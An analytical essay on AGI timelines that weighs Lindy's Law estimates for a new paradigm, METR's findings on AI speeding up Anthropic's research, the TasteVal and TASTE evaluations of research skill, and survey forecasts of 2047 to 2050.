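We can compare both with what happened. Programmers began building agents around GPT-4 within weeks of its release in March 2023, with poor results. o1 came out a year and a half later, and agents that could do a day's work on software came later still. So agency was a real obstacle, and companies took years to largely overcome it. Reliability has improved but is still a problem. Lasting learning still has no public solution almost four years after the post, though leading companies have openly discussed the problem for well over a year.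 Unless one of them has an unreleased solution, the problem has lasted much longer than the six months.

Much of the progress since 2023 also came from reasoning models, which were not yet in use when Conjecture's staff wrote. Epoch AI found that these models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This supports the prediction that researchers would keep overcoming obstacles, but counts against the idea that the methods known in early 2023 needed only a few short bursts of effort. Conjecture's six-month prediction was wrong, and its five-year prediction doesn't run out until early 2028. Its staff were still closer to what happened than the many forecasters who expected slow progress.

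### Does a new paradigm mean a long wait?

People who think language models can't become AGI often say that the field needs a new paradigm, meaning a general approach that many later systems can build on. They tend to conclude that AGI is far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, but rejects the conclusion.

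Alexander asks how much of the present approach AGI would share, and so how far back any wrong turn happened. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually place the wrong turn at language models and the transformer, which date from 2017. If they are right, the field needs another advance of about that size. If the wrong turn came earlier, the field may need one as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

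He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *T* years has an even chance of lasting *T* more. The law's usual form is the Median Group's Pareto formula with *a* set to 1, which gives the figures in the table.

| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | 25 per cent chance within | 50 per cent chance within | 75 per cent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
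| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25 per cent chance of a new paradigm within three to five years, which is about as long as believers in language models expect AGI to take. But the same rule gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years, which he doesn't mention. The rule supports his claim that needing a new paradigm doesn't guarantee a long wait, but it can't show that the wait will be short.

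One of his readers objected that the rule was a statistical argument from a single case. Another pointed out that anyone who had applied it in 2018 would have expected the next paradigm a year later. A third joked that people have lived without AGI for 300,000 years and so should expect 300,000 more.

The rule is at least right that a long wait without success should usually increase how much longer we expect to wait. Suppose a missing idea is equally likely to be easy, taking two years to find on average, or hard, taking 50. We then have an even chance of finding it within about five years, although the average wait is 26 years. If five years pass without success, the probability that the idea is hard rises from 50 to 92 per cent. In this example, someone who says "probably within five years" and someone who says "26 years on average" hold the same view.

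Another reader thought the shrinking gaps between advances were a better guide than Lindy's Law. Alexander's list has multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. The gaps are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. However, the later entries may be smaller advances, and people remember more of the small advances from recent years.

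Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would produce results quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the chips. As long as language models keep improving with scale, the big companies have little reason to risk a different approach. If the improvement stops, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try proposals they already have, and then he expects progress to continue from where language models left off.

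One reader objected that smaller laboratories can't afford to compete on scale, so they already have every reason to try the alternatives, and somebody might have found a good one by now if it were easy to find. Alexander could answer that a small laboratory lacks the chips to show that an idea works at full size, which is true of some ideas but probably not all. The new approach also might not build on the progress of language models. Several people who work on continual learning, including Javed, expect to have to train such systems from scratch. The companies would then keep their chips and data but lose many of their refinements to the old approach.

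The history of neural networks partly supports both sides. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, would lead to machines that could walk, talk and be conscious. Transformer recounts that by 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules. For example, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Today's language models descend from Rosenblatt's approach.

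So the right general idea was available for half a century before it became dominant. Much of that delay came from a lack of computing power and data. Companies now have plenty of both, so a neglected proposal could succeed much faster today. But somebody would still have to recognise the right proposal, and the experts of the 1970s backed the wrong approach for years.

### What if AI does the research?

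Estimates based on past discoveries assume that people will go on doing research at about their usual pace, but the pace at Anthropic has increased. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found progress there had doubled in speed on well-specified tasks, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR based this finding on 11 weeks of work between August and October 2026, in which a small team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

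The estimate is rough. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes that the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also cautions that the index consists of easily checked tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

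METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Few people had predicted such a large contribution. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

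Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls they said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but the two figures could both be accurate. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

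Making half of the work twelve times as fast makes the whole only 1.85 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole would be only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to programming. He argues that faster coding soon stops helping when the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. An example in the discussion of his argument is product development, where faster coding lets a team test more ideas but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

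AI could greatly shorten the work on even a very hard problem, but only if it helps with whatever part of the research is holding people up. Suppose a missing idea would take researchers 50 years at the pace they kept before AI began to help. If AI doubles the speed of every part of the work now, and that speedup itself doubles each year, they would find the idea in a little over four years. If half of the work stays at the old pace, they would need at least 25 years, however good AI became at the other half.

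METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this. Infobae reports that METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. People still direct the research at Anthropic. In a statement included in Chan and Huamani's article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

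### Well-posed problems and missing ideas

A problem is well posed if people can state exactly what they want and recognise a solution. The Riemann hypothesis is about as well posed as a problem can be. Mathematicians had known its exact statement since 1859 and agreed that it was worth solving. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

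Someone looking for the missing idea behind lasting learning has none of these advantages. Researchers disagree about what would count as a solution, and there may be a better question that nobody has asked. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it properly could take a training run that costs millions of dollars.

Still, the proof probably took more than calculation. Generations of excellent mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis, so the solution must have involved something they had missed. But the proof doesn't show how well AI would have done alone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so a person chose the problem and at least some of the direction.

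AI research itself is a closer comparison. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight tasks to test how well models design experiments and learn from the results. A sample task, not used in the test, is to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text in all nine. The model being tested only describes the experiments to run. A second, fixed model writes the code and runs the experiments, so programming skill doesn't affect the result.

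Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and paid them to read up on the subject first. Each researcher, human or AI, had 40 hours on one high-end chip, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each task. A model counts as twice as efficient as an expert if it reaches the same score in half the chip time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost 282 dollars, compared with 9,123 dollars for the experts.

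The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much faster at reaching results that experts can reach, but their ability to go beyond those results has improved less, and that ability probably matters more for finding a missing idea.

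Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had come up with anything new. They had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality.

| Class | What the submission does |
|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows a known recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings |
| Composed | Combines known components in a new way |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a known component |
| Invented | Contains a component that isn't in the literature |

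None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, including failed ones. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. Perhaps nobody needed an invention to do well on these tasks, or 40 hours on one chip was too little to produce one. The test therefore shows that AI can do the ordinary work of experimental research very well, but leaves open whether it can do the rarer work of invention.

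The tasks also come with a score that tells the researcher whether an experiment helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts might also have done worse if they hadn't been able to see the score. But we would expect a drop if part of the models' skill depends on having a clear target.

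*TasteVal* doesn't test the choice of problem. Anthropic's TASTE test comes closer. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI-safety research, and the model has to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the answer key an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time with maximum reasoning. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with so few pairs the model's true figure could be from about 50 to 70 per cent.

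The low score may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the model's ability. Before the researchers discussed their ratings, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. If experts can't tell which of two proposals is better, it is hard to train a model to do it or to show that people are good at it.

Choosing well may matter less if researchers can turn a vague problem into several well-posed ones. For example, they could ask AI for a training method that raises the gain on *Continual Learning Bench* above 80 per cent without lowering scores on a set of older tasks, and then let it run thousands of experiments. Narrow targets have led to big ideas before. The transformer's designers tested it mainly on translation, which has a numerical score, and it turned out to be useful for many other tasks. But the method AI finds might raise the score without solving the underlying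 problem, as a small specialised model did on ARC-AGI-2.

So skill at well-posed problems probably carries over in part. It should help most with problems for which researchers already have a good test, and least with gaps that nobody has recognised yet. Continual learning is closer to having such a test than it was two years ago.

People who forecast the effects of AI research have to take a position on whether the remaining work is small. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the skills they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the skills they did.

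### Why do other forecasters say 2047 or 2050?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, collected much later dates in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters for AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The survey asked forecasters to assume that this happens this century. Without that assumption, someone who sees a 20 per cent chance that it doesn't would have an even later median.

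Some of the delay comes from the word "every", because the date depends on the last occupation in which AI overtakes the best professionals. Suppose there were 100 such occupations, and that AI overtook the best professionals in each after five years on average, independently of the others. By the formula for simultaneous work, the last occupation would take about 26 years, until 2052. This exaggerates the effect because real occupations aren't independent. A model that can learn on the job would improve at most of them together. But the example shows how someone could expect AI to overtake most professions around 2030 but all of them only near 2050.

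The forecasters also answered before the autumn's proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. The superforecasters' poor recent record, which Todd documented, is another good reason to suspect their date is too late.

Neither point removes the disagreement with Hassabis. His definition of AGI is in some ways stricter than the institute's milestone because it includes physical skill, yet he expects AGI about two decades earlier. The panel could agree that one or two breakthroughs are missing and still keep its dates if it expects one of them to be very hard to find or expects little help from AI in finding it.
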